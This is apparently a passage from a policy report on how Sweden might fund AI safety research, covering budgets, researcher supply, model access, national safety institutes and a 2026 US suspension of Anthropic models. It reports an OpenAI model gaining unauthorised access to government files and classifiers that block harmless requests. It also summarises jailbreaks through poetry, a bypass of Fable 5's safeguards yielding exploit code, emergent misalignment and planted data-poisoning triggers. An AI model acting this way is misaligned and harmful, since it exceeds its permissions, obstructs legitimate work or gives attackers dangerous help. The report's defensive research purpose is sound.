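| Co-financing of projects in Digital Europe, an EU technology programme | SEK 160 million a year | An increase, with no amount given |

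The Cybercampus decision came before the Commission reported, so it cannot be a response to the roadmap. The clusters of excellence are the most promising source of money for a safety group. The Swedish Research Council runs the programme, which also includes new AI research institutes, and the government wants it to include doctoral training. A group working on alignment or interpretability could apply, but the government wants the programme to produce "groundbreaking and competitive solutions", so a better product may be easier to justify than a better way to detect deception in a model.

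The 2026 budget has the same priorities. Finansdepartementet's *Presentationsbilder vid pressträff 6 oktober 2025* (2025), a set of slides from the Ministry of Finance, lists no AI safety research among the items funded by the AI and data package. Those items include a shared AI workshop for public authorities, the AI factory, a regulatory sandbox (a supervised setting for trying out new systems), AI in health care and the digitisation of archives.

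More recent decisions deal with cyberattacks. The government has told the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency FRA, to coordinate Swedish work on the cybersecurity risks of AI. Its reason, given in *Uppdrag till Försvarets radioanstalt att samordna och stärka samhällets arbete med cybersäkerhet*, is that recent AI models can find weaknesses in software. The centre had to report by 13 November 2026 and propose how to continue, but only with measures that fit its expected budget. Under a related assignment, FRA and the armed forces are to develop AI for cyber defence. They also have to do this within existing budgets, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *FRA and the Swedish Armed Forces to develop AI against cyber threats*. Both assignments should help protect Swedish networks, but neither pays researchers to find out why a model behaves badly or how to keep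 it under human control.

The September 2026 election has raised AI's political standing but has not made funding more certain. A centre-left coalition won, but the Centre Party then changed sides and Ulf Kristersson returned as prime minister, according to a Reuters report carried by Boursorama, *Le nouveau gouvernement suédois veut relancer la croissance*. He leads a four-party minority government. Elisabeth Thand Ringqvist, the new minister for enterprise, is responsible for AI. She told the columnist Cavling, in *Nya näringsministern*, that she considered AI the government's most important issue, in the same way as cutting emissions, and that it had to shape all of the government's work.

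The money is less secure than that suggests. The transitional budget for 2027 drops about SEK 1.4 billion of planned research spending, according to Omni's *Försvaret och Kriminalvården vinnare* (2026). Omni gives no breakdown, so it is unclear whether the AI clusters would lose money. The Sweden Democrats, whose votes the government needs, said they would vote against its budget. The vote on the main framework is due on 9 December 2026, according to Fakti's *Kristersson presents government with a female majority*. Boursorama reports that Kristersson was expected to stay on if he lost the vote and to seek broader support for a new budget.

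The strategy, the action plan and the 2026 package therefore set aside nothing specifically for AI safety research. Some money probably still reaches it, since university researchers can choose safety topics within general grants. The government claims that Swedish research in "AI security" is world-leading but names no research group. KTH, the clearest centre for security research, hosts Cybercampus and a cyber defence centre that it founded with the armed forces in 2020. WASP-HS, a sister programme to WASP, studies how AI affects people and society. The best-known Swedish academic working on catastrophic risk is probably Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. A few researchers like him can start a field but can't supervise dozens of doctoral students.

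### Can Sweden turn more money into more research?

Absorptive capacity is how much extra research money a country's researchers and institutions can turn into good research. It is limited because most research spending goes on people, and a country cannot train experienced people quickly. In 1998 the economist Austan Goolsbee argued that some government research funding raises scientists' pay instead of producing more science. He found that pay rose with federal research spending in the United States, especially for specialists in defence-related fields, such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. He concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves might be 30 to 50 per cent too high.

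The size of the effect depends on the supply elasticity of researchers, *e*, which is the percentage by which the amount of research work on offer rises when pay rises by 1 per cent. Suppose all the money goes on pay and a government raises spending by a small percentage, *g*. If pay rises by *w* per cent, the amount of research rises by *ew* per cent. The two increases together use up the new money:

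g = w + ew = w(1 + e)

Pay therefore rises by *g*/(1 + *e*) per cent and research by *ge*/(1 + *e*) per cent. With *e* at 0.5, a 10 per cent increase in spending raises pay by 6.7 per cent and research by 3.3 per cent. Two thirds of the extra money goes to researchers who were already working. Large increases have to be compounded, so doubling the budget at the same elasticity would raise pay by 59 per cent and research by 26 per cent.

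The higher pay also affects employers who receive no grant. Swedish companies must match what the universities now offer to keep their machine-learning specialists, or do less research. Because companies account for most Swedish research spending, the effect on them could cancel part of the gain.

Recruiting from abroad makes the supply of researchers more elastic. A modest rise in pay may attract few new researchers within Sweden, where almost everyone qualified already has a job, but many more from the rest of the world. Suppose four fifths of the supply is domestic, with an elasticity of 0.5, and one fifth is international, with an elasticity of 5, giving a weighted average of 1.4. The same 10 per cent increase would then raise research by 5.8 per cent and pay by 4.2 per cent. These elasticities are illustrations, not estimates for Sweden, but WASP's 67 recruits show that researchers will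 come when the offer is good enough. The Commission also argued for recruiting leading AI specialists abroad, because Sweden had too few in the short term and would need time to train its own.

The model needs some adjustment for AI safety. Compute sells at world prices, so spending on it doesn't raise anyone's pay. Swedish universities also tend to pay doctoral students by fixed scales, so a shortage of students is more likely to lead to empty posts or weaker applicants than to higher pay. More importantly, AI safety is a tiny part of the market for AI researchers. Twenty new positions would hardly affect pay in a country with thousands of people who could apply. Most of the people hired would come from other areas of AI, and the main loss would be the work they gave up.

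For a small field, the tighter limit is probably supervision. Suppose Sweden had five professors who could supervise alignment research well, each with time for three doctoral students. The country could then train fifteen students at once. If a ministry paid for forty, the other twenty-five would learn from people who were new to the subject. Some would still do well, but the ministry would get much less expertise than it had paid for.

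Administrative rules can also limit how much funding a country can use. Relative to its population, Sweden generally takes part less in EU research and technology programmes than the other Nordic countries. The Commission called one cause a catch-22. Applicants to Digital Europe had to show they already had Swedish co-financing, but Vinnova, the state innovation agency, could promise money only to projects that had their other funding in place. Vinnova could also approve funding for only one year at a time, although many EU projects last longer. Changing such rules may produce more research per krona than another grant programme, because the researchers and much of the money are already there.

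### Do the researchers stay?

Zeki's figures show departures from Sweden and arrivals nearly in balance, which is reassuring about the total but gives little indication of whether the graduates of a training programme stay. Sweden could be losing newly trained specialists and gaining an equal number of people with different skills, and the net figure would be the same. The Commission's account of WASP counts students admitted, PhDs awarded and researchers recruited, but not the graduates who stayed.

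The Commission wrote that Swedish migration rules often forced foreign researchers to leave after completing a doctorate in the country, and that Sweden stood out badly in this respect. The government was already reviewing the rules. A longer residence permit costs almost nothing compared with the training, so losing researchers this way was unusually wasteful.

The Commission wanted SEK 2.4 billion for 600 doctorates over ten years, or SEK 4 million each. If half the graduates leave, Sweden pays SEK 8 million for each expert it gains. The Commission also proposed 200 postdoctoral positions, at SEK 2.5 million each, partly so that doctoral students and researchers from abroad could continue their careers in Sweden. Such a position may be better value than another doctorate if it keeps someone who would otherwise leave, but it adds nothing if that person already planned to stay.

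Whether emigration counts as a loss depends on the programme's purpose. If a Swedish PhD joins the safety team at Anthropic or the UK AI Security Institute, Sweden loses someone who could advise its ministers and teach its students. The world may still gain, since she now works where she can affect how companies build and test frontier models. She may also keep writing papers with her former colleagues, and the research on scientific collaborators suggests that ideas spread easily between people who have already worked together. A programme could reasonably count her as a success if it aims to reduce global risk, but not if it aims to give Sweden its own expertise. The government should therefore decide on the purpose before it chooses how to measure success.

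### What spending at home can buy

The best argument for a domestic programme is that ministers need quick advice they can trust. If a frontier lab announced a model with new hacking abilities, a Swedish region might have to decide within days whether its hospitals should disconnect certain systems. Someone would have to read the developer's technical report, judge how much of it applies to Swedish hospitals, and discuss confidential weaknesses with the security services. A grant to a group in California wouldn't provide that person. The Commission's idea of an institute with the intelligence agencies on its council fits this need well, even with a staff of twenty.

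Teaching is another reason to spend at home. A professor recruited at forty can run courses and supervise theses for twenty-five years, and many of her students will go on to work for companies or public authorities. Most will never do AI safety research, but they may recognise a bad evaluation when a supplier presents one. The country also gains people who can apply for international grants, take a post at a foreign institute, or judge whether a foreign proposal deserves Swedish money. A government that wants to fund research abroad but has no experts of its own must rely on recommendations from people who may be seeking the money themselves.

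A smaller programme than WASP could also provide these benefits. At the Commission's prices, 20 doctorates, 10 postdocs and 5 visiting professors in AI safety would cost SEK 135 million. The Commission also proposed combined positions, in which researchers split their time between a university and a company or public authority. Each would cost the state SEK 0.7 million if the other employer paid half. Ten of them would bring the total to SEK 142 million over ten years, or about SEK 14 million a year. That is 3 per cent of the government's AI and data package for 2026.

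The order of spending matters more than it seems from these figures. If Sweden announced all twenty doctoral places at once, it could immediately run into the shortage of supervisors. It would do better to begin with the visiting professors and the combined positions, and add doctoral places as the number of good supervisors grows. The combined positions are particularly useful for a government that has decided against an institute or is still undecided. A researcher who splits the week evenly between KTH and the National Cyber Security Centre gives the state some expertise immediately and can help it judge whether a larger investment is worthwhile.

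## What can be studied without a frontier lab's models, and can a national institute get access?

A researcher who splits her week between KTH and the National Cyber Security Centre can do little for the Swedish state if she can't use the models it worries about. Model access means what a researcher is allowed to do with a model, from sending it questions to inspecting its internal parameters or testing it before release. Much safety research needs no permission from a frontier lab, but testing a model before release does, and in 2026 the US government began to influence which foreigners could do it.

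### What each level of access allows

Theoretical work needs no model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang proved a lower limit on how often a language model invents facts. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, as an obscure person's might, a model fresh from its first stage of training should get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong, assuming it guesses instead of declining to answer. Most of the authors worked at OpenAI, but a mathematician in Uppsala could have found the proof, and anyone can check it. The proof can't show how often a particular chatbot invents birthdays after further training, which requires testing that chatbot.

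Governance research, such as Schwab and colleagues' comparison of twenty jurisdictions, also relies mainly on public documents, which rarely show whether a lab follows its own safety framework.

Researchers can retrain an open-weight model, alter it and record its internal activity. Turner, Soligo and colleagues did all of this in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and a companion paper. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. The team trained small open-weight models on bad medical advice, and the models then sometimes gave harmful answers about unrelated subjects. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, which can run on a laptop. The team also found a pattern of internal activity that accompanied the harmful answers, and suppressing this pattern greatly reduced those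 answers. Such experiments can't establish whether the strongest closed models work the same way inside.

Anyone with a paid account can send questions to a commercial model. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times) reports that academics in Italy, which has no frontier lab, used poetry to trick a model into giving instructions related to bombs. A model can answer a request written as a poem that it would refuse in plain prose. This kind of research is cheap and can reveal faults in products that millions of people use.

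However, the researcher sees only the answers and may not know exactly what produced them. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, runs behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests about hacking. When they block a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously, so they also block many harmless requests. A Swedish security researcher would therefore be testing the model and its filters together, and the filters might stop legitimate experiments. Anthropic also keeps data from Fable 5 users for 30 days, which could rule out tests on confidential material.

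Some companies offer fine-tuning, which is further training on the customer's own data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's service to discover emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. They supplied 6,000 examples in which the answers contained code with security flaws but did not mention them. The retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for flawed code for a security class, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered.

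Betley and colleagues found the problem using a service open to ordinary customers, but explaining it in GPT-4o required access to the model's internal workings, which they did not have. Researchers at OpenAI had that access, and later in 2025 they reported internal features resembling a "toxic persona" that became more active after such training.

Testing before release gives the developer time to act on the results. In the weeks before Fable 5's launch in June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, the US government and private organisations tried to defeat its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), these testers and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours trying, and nobody found a method that unlocked a broad range of hacking abilities. An outsider with a paid account could have run similar tests only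 after the launch. Even the UK institute's access is limited. The Star reports that its researchers receive no information about how companies train their leading models.

### How far behind the open models are, and what an experiment costs

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. The average gap on the index was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months and around 7 points.

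For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6, slightly more than GPT-5, which had come out the previous August. GPT-5.5 came out three days after Kimi K2.6 and scored 158.2. The lag also varies by ability. On a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, open-weight models were about seven months behind. Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests, so an average based on such tests can understate the gap.

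A four-month delay matters little for most alignment questions. A researcher who wants to know how training on bad examples changes a model can probably learn as much from Kimi K2.6 as from GPT-5.5. The delay matters much more for warnings about new hacking skills, because attackers may already be using the closed model when an open one catches up. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so Western researchers depend on decisions made in Beijing and Hangzhou as well as San Francisco. But once thousands of people have downloaded a model, neither a company nor a government can easily withdraw it.

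The computing cost of a safety experiment varies enormously. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, which is a word or part of a word. For a model with *N* parameters that learns from *D* tokens, the number of operations, *C*, is

C ≈ 6ND

Repeating the flawed-code experiment on an open-weight model of 32 billion parameters, using 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, would take about 5.8 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations. An H100 chip can manage perhaps 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second in practice, so this would take about 24 minutes on one chip. The table compares this with training a medium-sized model from scratch and with Epoch AI's estimates for two well-known models. Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 estimate speculative.

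| Training run | Operations | Hours on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning 32 billion parameters on 3 million tokens | 5.8 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 0.4 |
| Training 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens | 2.0 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 14,000 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4 million |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 46 million |

In a 2025 study of data poisoning, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with up to 13 billion parameters and found that they could plant a hidden trigger with only about 250 doctored documents. Training one model of the largest size would cost about $42,000 at $3 an hour per chip, and a careful study needs many models. A university group could afford the fine-tuning experiment from its ordinary budget, but would need a special grant or time on a national supercomputer for the poisoning study.

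Memory also limits which models an institute can run. At two bytes per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes and fits on one H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. A trillion-parameter model takes up 500 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte per parameter, so it needs a server with about eight such chips. A country that owns a supercomputer can easily provide that. For most experiments on open-weight models, Sweden is more likely to have too few supervisors than too few chips.

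### What deep access took in Britain

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI systems and does or funds research on their risks. Unlike most university groups, it can offer a frontier lab full-time testing staff, protection of the model and the results from theft, and an agreement signed on behalf of a government. The lab needs such assurances because a list of ways to defeat a model's safeguards would be valuable to criminals.

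Britain's institute has the best-documented access of any outside the United States. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it didn't release to the public because it could find and exploit software flaws. The Star reports that the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States with access for safety testing. The institute published findings six days after the announcement. One of its tests is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. The institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster.

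The British government has backed the institute with £360 million, and it had roughly 100 employees in spring 2026. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive about $10 million that year. The British staff came from intelligence agencies, universities and companies including OpenAI and Google. Those below senior leadership could earn up to £145,000 a year, and many had turned down far more at AI companies. Sweden would have to compete for the same people, probably with lower salaries and without London's large AI workforce.

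The institute's political and industry connections must also have made it easier to obtain models. It grew out of a 2023 meeting at Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Ian Hogarth, its co-founder and chair, had been an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. These connections also give outsiders a reason to ask how critical of the labs the institute can be. It has no regulatory power and keeps much of its research private.

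The companies also benefit from the arrangement. The institute's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team passes its findings to the developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. A small country that wants similar access would need to offer testing that the developer couldn't easily get from the British or American government.

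### How other national institutes compare

Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Japan have all chosen cheaper models. The table's budget figures cover different periods and activities, so they are only a rough guide to scale.

| Country | Public money | Organisation and staff | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £360 million | State institute with about 100 staff | Own tests and research, plus grants |
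| Canada | CA$50 million over five years | Federal office working with two research bodies | Grants through CIFAR and projects at the National Research Council |
| Australia | A$29.9 million | Institute within the federal government | Monitoring and evaluation of AI systems |
| Singapore | S$50 million for the Digital Trust Centre from 2022 | University centre, named as the national institute in 2024 | University research on testing and trustworthy AI |
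| South Korea | Funded through ETRI, a state research institute | About 30 staff planned at the 2024 launch | Own evaluation research |
| Japan | Funded through IPA, a state technology agency | Small secretariat that works with ministries | Guides to evaluation and red teaming |

Canada spends its money mainly on researchers. CIFAR, a research organisation that also runs much of the national AI strategy, chooses university projects for the institute. This suits a country with strong AI departments and gives it a group of academics who can advise the government. The institute's CA$10 million a year would not pay for a testing body like Britain's, even if it all went on staff.

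The Australian government announced its institute in November 2025 and planned to open it in early 2026. According to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Australia forms new institute to strengthen AI safety*, the institute is to follow technical developments, assess risks, share its findings with regulators and advise businesses and the public. These tasks may leave a small staff little time for deep testing. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, visited Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, which gave Australia a chance to learn from the British experience.

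The Star reported that Britain's institute was the only one outside the United States with access to Mythos for safety testing in April 2026. If so, none of the five had access, though some may have tested other unreleased models under confidential agreements. Japan's institute had signed a memorandum on AI evaluation with Anthropic in October 2025, which suggests that a signed agreement doesn't guarantee access to the most sensitive models. A ministry judging such an agreement should ask which models the institute received, how long before release, and whether it could test them with the safeguards switched off.

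### What the institutes do together

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The network's new name reflected a narrower purpose, which was to work on how to measure advanced AI reliably. That is easier to agree on than how governments should regulate it.

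Joint tests are the network's most concrete work. Two institutes can score the same model differently because they word questions differently or disagree about what counts as a harmful answer. In an exercise that Singapore led and published in 2025, members tested two models in ten languages, including Japanese, Korean, Farsi and Kiswahili. They translated a common set of prompts about crime, privacy and other harms, and tried known methods of getting around safeguards. Speakers of each language then compared their own verdicts with those of an AI grader.

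The safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. The AI grader also made enough mistakes that people still had to check its work. Both findings are useful to a country like Sweden, whose language makes up a tiny share of most training data. A Swedish team could test whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in Swedish, which a developer in California may not have anyone who can do well.

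A later joint exercise tested agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. Agents are harder to compare than chatbots because the result depends on how many steps they may take, which tools they have and how many attempts they get. Changing one of these settings can make the same agent look safer or more dangerous, so the members need common rules before they can trust one another's results.

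The language exercise used Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, both of which researchers could download, so the members could learn from one another without any lab granting special access. This is a good reason for a small institute to join, but membership alone won't give it access to a model like Mythos.

### How access can be withdrawn

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. On Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

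A Swedish citizen who had emigrated to work on safety at Anthropic would have lost access along with her former colleagues in Stockholm. Sending researchers to a frontier lab therefore does not guarantee continued access to its models.

The government never published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as its most likely legal basis. The law allows the Commerce Department to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department had often done this for chip sales to China, but never so broadly. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

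The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic argued that this was routine defensive work. In its tests, many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. The company had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government has not published evidence that would let outsiders compare the two views. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the method in over 99 per cent of cases.

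On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed "certain trusted partners", all of them American organisations, to use Mythos 5 again (letter quoted in Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the order for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, nineteen days after the cut-off. Frenkel and Swanson report in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models* that the department kept the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

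Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write in *Access is Not Safety* that Anthropic opened Project Glasswing to European organisations, including the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO, on 2 June. They say the model was Mythos 5, but Anthropic released that version a week later, so the organisations probably first got access to an earlier Mythos model. The order ended the Europeans' access on 12 June. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey conclude that mid-sized economies should build a frontier model together, partly because access alone gives a country no say over how companies train their models.

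Britain then lost some of its access too. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the UK institute, which had never before missed pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The company said only a set of American organisations had the model. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month.

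Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. An American official said that the government wanted to secure US systems first and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

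An executive order of 2 June already provided for American priority. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the order provides for a voluntary preview by the US government before any other trusted partner. A delay of a few weeks could use up the whole period in which a foreign institute can test a model before release.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had withdrawn its request. The change followed lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The White House and the companies had not commented when The Business Times published *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Britain, which had a large institute and a close alliance with Washington, seems to have regained its access within weeks,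 but Canada or Sweden might have waited longer.

A research funder can reduce the damage from such interruptions by asking applicants who plan to use a closed model which open-weight model they would switch to, and whether they could still answer their main question with it. Researchers studying how models respond to training on bad examples probably could. A study of Mythos's hacking skills needs Mythos itself, so its funder should either accept the risk openly or insist on a written access agreement, knowing that a government order can override it.

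### Sweden's contact point for AI companies

On 9 July 2026, eight days after Mythos returned, the Swedish government made the National Cyber Security Centre the national contact point for companies that build advanced AI models. In the same decision, the government also told the centre to coordinate Swedish work on AI and cybersecurity, including Sweden's position in European and international forums. The government worried that defenders would have less time to fix software flaws before someone attacks, when the systems for sorting and ranking flaws are already strained by the number of reports.

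A contact point is useful even without a testing laboratory. In September 2026 Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. If the same happened to a Swedish authority, OpenAI would know whom to call, and the centre could warn other authorities. The centre could also ask Anthropic to let Swedish organisations use a model like Mythos to find flaws in their own systems. It is part of an intelligence agency and used to handling secrets, which should reassure a company worried about leaks.

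But the centre's remit covers only cybersecurity, and the decision doesn't assign it to test models or publish evaluations. A safety institute would also study, for example, whether a model resists being switched off or helps someone make a biological weapon. Access for defence also differs from access for safety testing, because a hospital that uses Mythos to find vulnerabilities in its network learns about the model only incidentally.

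The centre could still grow into something larger, starting with a few researchers who hold posts at both KTH and the centre. They could test models in Swedish, join the network's exercises, and build a track record that a frontier lab could assess before trusting them with an unreleased model. Sweden has no institute to represent it in the network, so it would first have to ask whether the centre could take part as an observer or a partner. This arrangement would cost far less than the SEK 30 million a year proposed for an institute, and the researchers could begin on open-weight models without anyone's permission.

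## How can a government pay for research in another country?

A new Swedish team could start by studying open-weight models, but it would have few experienced colleagues nearby. The government could also pay people who already work on AI safety in London or Berkeley, or send its own researchers to join them. A state acting alone has four main ways to pay for research abroad.

| Instrument | Who applies | Who selects | Who holds the contract | What returns home |
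|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant open to foreign institutions | A university or non-profit abroad | The home funder | The foreign institution | Published results and contact with the team |
| Grant that moves with a researcher | A researcher who already has a home grant | The home funder | Her old or new employer | Results and a tie to a former colleague |
| Fellowship abroad | A recent PhD | The home funder | The home university or the fellow | A trained person, if she comes back |
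| Contract for a product | A non-profit abroad | The ministry or its agent | The non-profit | A test set or database, and the right to use it |

### Opening a call to foreign institutions

The UK AI Security Institute opened its Challenge Fund in March 2025 to universities and non-profits in Britain and abroad. The fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project. The UK government described it as a £5 million programme, enough for 25 to 100 grants.

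Applicants for a grant from the AI Security Institute first submit a short expression of interest. If the institute shortlists them, one of its researchers, called a research sponsor, helps them develop the full proposal. According to the institute's *Grants* page, this stage typically takes two weeks, and a decision follows within four weeks. Applicants must also propose research that would not happen without the money (a test of additionality), but they all have a reason to claim this.

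The first version of the fund suited large universities better than small non-profits. According to the AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* (2025) listing, the institute would pay at the end of a project, after approving a final report. A non-profit with a £200,000 grant would have had to cover the whole sum itself until then. Within three months the fund had received over a hundred applications and plenty of feedback, and the institute switched to monthly payments in arrears, according to its *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*. The grants page doesn't name any projects the fund has supported, so although the applications show there was demand for the money, we can't tell from these sources what it achieved.

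A funder can also accept foreign applicants but limit which ones it pays or how much they receive. ARIA (2024), a British agency for ambitious research with £800 million in funding, mainly funds people based in Britain. It pays foreign organisations if it believes they can significantly improve a programme that can benefit the country. If a foreign recipient commercialises the results, ARIA charges a small royalty. UKRI (2024), Britain's main public research funder, allowed researchers from other rich countries to help lead projects in its Ayrton Challenge Programme, but covered at most 30 per cent of their full costs.

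### Letting a grant move with the researcher

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) can let researchers continue their grants when they move abroad. Under its *Money follows Researcher* rules, an alignment researcher in Zurich with two years left on a grant could take a job in Berkeley and ask to continue the project. She could manage it from abroad while the work stays in Switzerland, or move it to her new employer. Projects can in principle move to any country, but the foundation decides case by case and gives no extra money or time after a transfer. Holders of early-career grants must wait until a year after the project starts, can get at most one more year of funding, and cannot take their own salaries with them.

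A British researcher with the same offer would probably lose her grant. UKRI rules last updated in 2023 allow transfers only to Austria, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland, and exclude fellowships. The Swedish Research Council gives moving abroad as an example of a reason to end a grant early. The university then has to return any unspent money.

The Swiss arrangement needs no new budget and saves projects that would otherwise stop halfway. But it applies to people who have already decided to leave, so a government can't use it to choose which foreign groups to support. It would be a useful addition to a Swedish programme that relied mainly on other ways of funding research abroad.

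### Fellowships, and whether the fellows come back

Sweden pays for researchers to work abroad. The Swedish Research Council (2024) offered international postdoctoral grants in the natural and engineering sciences, worth SEK 1.3 million a year for 18 to 36 months, plus SEK 50,000 a year for an accompanying family. Applicants had to be about to finish their doctorates or have finished them within the past two years. The grant recipient works in a research group abroad but is employed by a Swedish university, so the Swedish state needs no contract with the host.

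STINT, a Swedish foundation for international research cooperation, pays a stipend of SEK 1 million for a project of at least one year, plus SEK 100,000 for each of up to two family members (STINT, 2026).

Neither scheme favours AI safety, and a small subject may struggle in open competition. Karolinska Institutet's *KI researchers dominate the Swedish Research Council's call for international postdocs* (2026) reports that 8 of 44 applications succeeded in the council's spring 2026 call in medicine and health, and that seven of the eight winners were at Karolinska. Medicine is a different field from AI safety, and Karolinska is exceptionally strong in it. Still, a government that wants fellows in alignment groups would do well to reserve places for them.

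There is little evidence on how many fellows return, and none of these Swedish sources gives a rate. Indirect evidence suggests that finding a position at home is an obstacle. The Swedish research foundation ÅForsk (2025) used to help about two researchers a year re-establish themselves in Sweden after a postdoctoral stay abroad. In 2025 it added SEK 12 million to help around eight. If the eight include the usual two, each additional returnee costs about SEK 2 million.

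Sweden can also recruit people who never held a Swedish fellowship. A panel that evaluated a Swedish Research Council programme for leading researchers from abroad found that all but a few of the recruits had moved a large part or all of their research to Sweden. These were established academics with generous offers, so a 30-year-old postdoc may not do the same. For younger researchers, the council now offers five-year grants of SEK 3 million a year, and Uppsala University's *The Swedish Research Council's programme for strategic recruitment of associate senior lecturers* tells departments to look for candidates working outside Sweden.

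A government could require researchers to return after it pays for their training abroad. Singapore's science agency, A*STAR, has long funded doctorates abroad on condition that recipients then work in Singapore or repay the money. The American Fulbright programme generally requires foreign fellows to spend two years in their home countries before they can settle in the United States. In 2016 the economists Shulamit Kahn and Megan MacGarvie used that requirement to study how being outside the United States affects scientists' research output. They found that it greatly reduced output in poor countries, but found no such reduction in rich ones. This is encouraging for Sweden, though the scientists they studied did not depend on access to frontier labs.

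Requiring fellows to return home achieves little if there are no suitable jobs there. An alignment researcher might spend her two obligatory years improving a bank's chatbot. A return grant would let her continue her own work, but it has to persuade enough additional fellows to return to justify its cost. Suppose a two-year fellowship costs SEK 2.6 million and half the fellows come back, so each returnee costs SEK 5.2 million. If every returnee also receives SEK 2 million, the share who return has to rise above 81 per cent before the cost per returnee falls. This calculation treats the grant only as an incentive, but the grant also pays for research, which is a good reason to offer it even if the share stays below 81 per cent.

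### Buying a defined product

A ministry can write a specification for something it needs, such as a set of Swedish-language prompts for testing chatbots or a database of AI incidents in hospitals, and pay a foreign non-profit to deliver it. The purchase may have to follow public procurement rules, so the ministry should expect to invite competing bids.

The closest documented parallel is in development research, where 3ie, an American non-profit, manages a research commissioning centre for Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (3ie, 2024). 3ie has used the centre to commission work on AI in agriculture. Organisations apply to 3ie, and those that win keep ownership of their reports, data and designs but give 3ie and the ministry a permanent, worldwide, royalty-free licence to use them. The British government can therefore use the results without owning them or managing every project itself.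 The example does not show what such an arrangement would cost, and it covers research rather than software or test data.

A test set would need stricter terms, because developers can train on published questions and a model may then pass without being safer. The contract should specify which questions stay secret, who may see them and who will replace them if they leak. For the Swedish prompts, it could also require two native speakers to judge each answer independently and agree in, say, nine cases out of ten. A ministry with no alignment expert can check this requirement on delivery, so a contract is the easiest of the four instruments for an inexperienced funder.

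### What Swedish rules allow

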